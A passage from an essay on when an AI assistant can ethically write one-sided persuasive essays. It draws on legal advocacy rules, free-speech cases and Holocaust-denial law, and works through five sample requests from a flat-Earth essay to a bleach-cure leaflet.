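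The European Court of Human Rights relied on this kind of injury in 2015, when it ruled in favour of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician. Switzerland had convicted him for denying that the mass killing of Armenians in 1915 was genocide. The court did not decide whether he was right. It found that he had not called for hatred or intolerance, and that a democracy did not need to convict him to protect Armenians. It contrasted his case with Holocaust denial, which it regarded as a form of antisemitism and especially dangerous in countries that had experienced Nazi crimes.

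Some people who know the harm of Holocaust denial best still oppose laws against it. Deborah Lipstadt, who had beaten David Irving in court, objected when Austria imprisoned him in 2006. She preferred to fight deniers with history, partly because prison can make them look like martyrs for free speech.

### What an advocate may argue

Lawyers argue assigned sides for a living, and people have long asked whether this is honest. In 1768 James Boswell, a young lawyer, asked his friend, the writer Samuel Johnson, about supporting a cause that you know to be bad. Johnson answered that a lawyer does not know a cause is bad until the judge has decided, because an argument that fails to convince the lawyer may convince the judge. Boswell then asked whether it was deceitful to pretend to feel strongly about a case. Johnson said it was not, because "everybody knows you are paid for affecting warmth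 for your client".

Boswell also worried that a lawyer might carry the pretence into his private life. Johnson thought a lawyer was no more likely to do this than an acrobat was to walk home on his hands. The experiments on lawyers suggest Johnson was too confident, since merely taking a side shifted their private views.

Johnson also set a limit. In a 1773 remark reproduced on the quotation site WIST, he said a lawyer must not tell what he knows to be a lie or produce a deed he knows to be false.

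The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, which most states have adopted in some form, make nearly the same distinction. A lawyer may argue a weak case as long as it has some basis in law and fact. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.1*, a good-faith argument for changing the law counts as such a basis. An official comment in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* adds that an advocate does not have to be impartial or vouch for the evidence.

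But a lawyer must not offer evidence that she knows to be false. Under the model rule reproduced in the Bradford Tax Institute's *Rule 3.3*, if she learns that important evidence she has already offered is false, she must correct it, telling the court if necessary. Vermont's version, *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 3.3*, allows her to present evidence that she believes, but does not know, to be false, though she "cannot ignore an obvious falsehood".

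A less familiar part of the model rule fits an assistant's essay better. Sometimes a judge hears only one side, such as when a client needs an emergency order before anyone can reach the opponent. The lawyer must then tell the judge all the important facts she knows, including those that hurt her client. At an ordinary hearing, she may leave out the damaging facts only because an opposing lawyer is there to raise them.

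Someone who reads a persuasive essay online is in much the same position as the judge who hears only one side. An assistant that followed the lawyers' rule when writing about vaccines for such a reader would have to include the large studies in the essay itself. Few people who asked for a persuasive essay would want that version, but it could still fairly describe why some parents suspect a link.

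American lawyers have argued in court that vaccines cause autism. About 5,000 families sought compensation from a federal programme on those grounds. In 2009 the officials who decide these claims rejected all three of the first test cases, after hearing experts from both sides. The families' lawyers did nothing wrong by bringing the cases, because they spoke for real clients, the government's lawyers answered them, and the people deciding understood what an advocate does.

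### The reader who never asked for the essay

Johnson's defence of lawyers and the defence of performative assertion both work only if the audience knows that the speaker may not be giving his own opinion. A user who asks for the vaccine essay knows that it is an exercise. If he posts it under his own name, it becomes his assertion. If he doesn't believe it, he is lying to his readers, but the assistant still has not lied to anyone.

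An essay can mislead people even when nobody has lied. A mother who blames a vaccine for her son's autism could ask the assistant for an essay making that case, post it and mean every word. A stranger who reads it could then come to believe something false. The performative defence answers the charge that the assistant lied, but it doesn't address the harm to the stranger.

Anthropic distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as users, from people whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. Someone who finds the essay online is not in the conversation, but her interests seem to matter for the same reason. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which does not include whether a stranger's child gets vaccinated.

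A defender of the assistant can reply that responsibility passes to the person who publishes the essay, since he decided to post it and could have written it himself or copied one of the many already online. Courts often reason similarly. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a second person freely and knowingly does harm, lawyers usually treat that act as the cause and do not look for earlier ones.

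This reply is good when the assistant had no reason to expect the user to publish the essay, but weaker when the user explains what the essay is for. If a customer asks for paper suitable for a ransom note, the stationer should not sell it to him. One person can also be fully responsible for a harm without excusing others who contributed to it. The kidnapper would be fully to blame for the kidnapping, and the stationer would still have done wrong.

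The reply also covers only one essay at a time, whereas a developer that trains an assistant to accept a kind of request decides on all such requests at once. Suppose that one requester in a hundred publishes the vaccine essay, each published essay reaches 1,000 people, and one reader in a thousand cancels an appointment because of it. On these invented figures, a single request leads on average to a hundredth of a cancelled appointment, which is easy to overlook, but a hundred thousand requests lead to 1,000. Each publisher is to blame for the cancellations his own essay causes, but the developer could have foreseen the total.

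Making false arguments easier to produce increases the total harm they do. A campaigner who wanted a hundred versions of an essay used to need money and willing writers, and some writers would have refused. An assistant removes both obstacles, and it argues for falsehoods better than most people do. The added harm depends on what people can already find. One more copy of a familiar anti-vaccine essay probably adds little, so the argument from scale is strongest for new falsehoods and for essays tailored to particular readers.

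### What falsity still counts for

Even an assistant that refused only because of harm would need to know whether a claim was false, because falsity is evidence of harm. People act on their beliefs, and actions based on false beliefs often go wrong. If an essay persuades people to take a drug, the harm depends largely on whether the drug works. Falsity is weaker evidence of harm when readers can do little with the belief, so an assistant should give it a lot of weight for claims about medicine and almost none for claims about the shape of the Earth.

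Falsehoods can also do damage without hurting any particular person. Each convincing false essay gives readers one more thing to check and one more reason to distrust accurate essays. Breyer compared falsely claiming a medal to misusing a trademark, because both make the real thing worth less. One false essay barely affects what people trust, but a hundred thousand might change it. This harm comes from publication, so it is a reason for care with op-eds and websites, but not with a page that a teacher hands out and collects after the lesson.

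Mill thought suppressing facts, misstating a case and misrepresenting the other side were among the gravest offences in public argument. He did not want the law to punish them, because people often commit them in good faith and a court could rarely prove otherwise. An assistant, unlike a court, can decline to suppress a fact without deciding whether the user is dishonest.

Invented evidence is objectionable because it can deceive even the person who asked for the argument, whether or not the argument does harm or its conclusion is true. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who used ChatGPT wanted arguments for his client's side, so he had little reason to object that they were one-sided, but he had believed the cases were real.

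### Five requests

The table sorts five requests by their conclusions and by whether readers or listeners will know the text is an exercise.

| Request | Conclusion | Harm if people believe it | Will the audience know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat-Earth essay for a science class | False | Very little | Yes |
| A leaflet for a parents' group promoting bleach as a cure for autism | False | Severe | No |
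| A speech denying the Holocaust for a debate club | False | Serious | Yes, inside the club |
| An invented study for a newspaper op-ed in favour of a carbon tax | Contested | Little from the conclusion itself | No |
| A case for a theory that most astronomers reject, for a university seminar | Doubtful | Almost none | Yes |

The assistant should write the flat-Earth essay. The teacher will answer it, and if a pupil posts it online, it probably won't harm a stranger who reads it. The assistant should use arguments that flat-earthers really make. If the teacher wants some invented measurements for pupils to catch, the assistant should list them separately for her.

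An AI assistant should refuse to write a leaflet persuading parents to treat autism with bleach. Sellers have promoted chlorine dioxide, an industrial bleach, as a cure for autism under names such as Miracle Mineral Solution. The United States Food and Drug Administration has warned that drinking it can cause severe vomiting, life-threatening low blood pressure and liver failure. Parents would act on the leaflet rather than use it to practise arguing, and they would give the bleach to children who cannot refuse it. Limiting the leaflet to true statements would not make it acceptable, because a selective set of true statements could still persuade parents to give their children bleach.

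Falsity matters here because it means the bleach has no benefit to weigh against the danger. Chemotherapy is also poisonous, but it treats cancer. The assistant could offer to write a message for a worried member to send to the group, explaining what the bleach does.

The Holocaust-denial speech is a harder case, because the club's members would know it was an exercise and another student could reply. German law exempts teaching and research from its ban, so a teacher there can show a class a denier's pamphlet and refute it. But this club is asking for a new denial speech good enough to win. As in Oswego County, there is no honest evidence to offer, and a Jewish student might have to listen. If someone copied the speech from the club's shared folder, it would also work as propaganda.

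The assistant should decline and suggest a different motion, such as whether a state should punish Holocaust denial. Lipstadt and the German Constitutional Court disagree about that, so both teams could make honest arguments.

The op-ed shows that an assistant can't judge a request only by whether the conclusion is false or harmful. Supporting a carbon tax is respectable, but suppose the user wants a paragraph about a study that never took place, with a named university and a 30 percent fall in emissions. Unlike the New York lawyer, he knows the study is invented, so the assistant would not be deceiving him, but it would be helping him deceive an editor and her readers. A novelist could reasonably ask for the same paragraph, because her readers would not take it as a report of real research.

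The assistant should refuse to invent the study for the op-ed but should offer to write the piece with real evidence, such as the Tax Foundation's paper on carbon pricing. A fake study could also damage the user's cause, because opponents who exposed it could use it as an excuse to dismiss the genuine research.

The seminar request needs little caution but a lot of skill. Suppose the students want the case for modified gravity, the rival to dark matter. The theory has real evidence behind it. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed a formula that uses only a galaxy's visible matter to predict how fast it rotates, and it works for many galaxies. The formula does worse with clusters of galaxies, where astronomers still need some unseen matter to explain their observations.

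If the assistant weakened the case because the theory is probably wrong, the students would face an opponent that was too easy to beat. If another student is going to argue for dark matter, the assistant can leave the evidence from galaxy clusters to her. If the essay is all the class will read on the subject, the assistant should mention that evidence, just as a lawyer must disclose unfavorable facts when the judge hears only one side.
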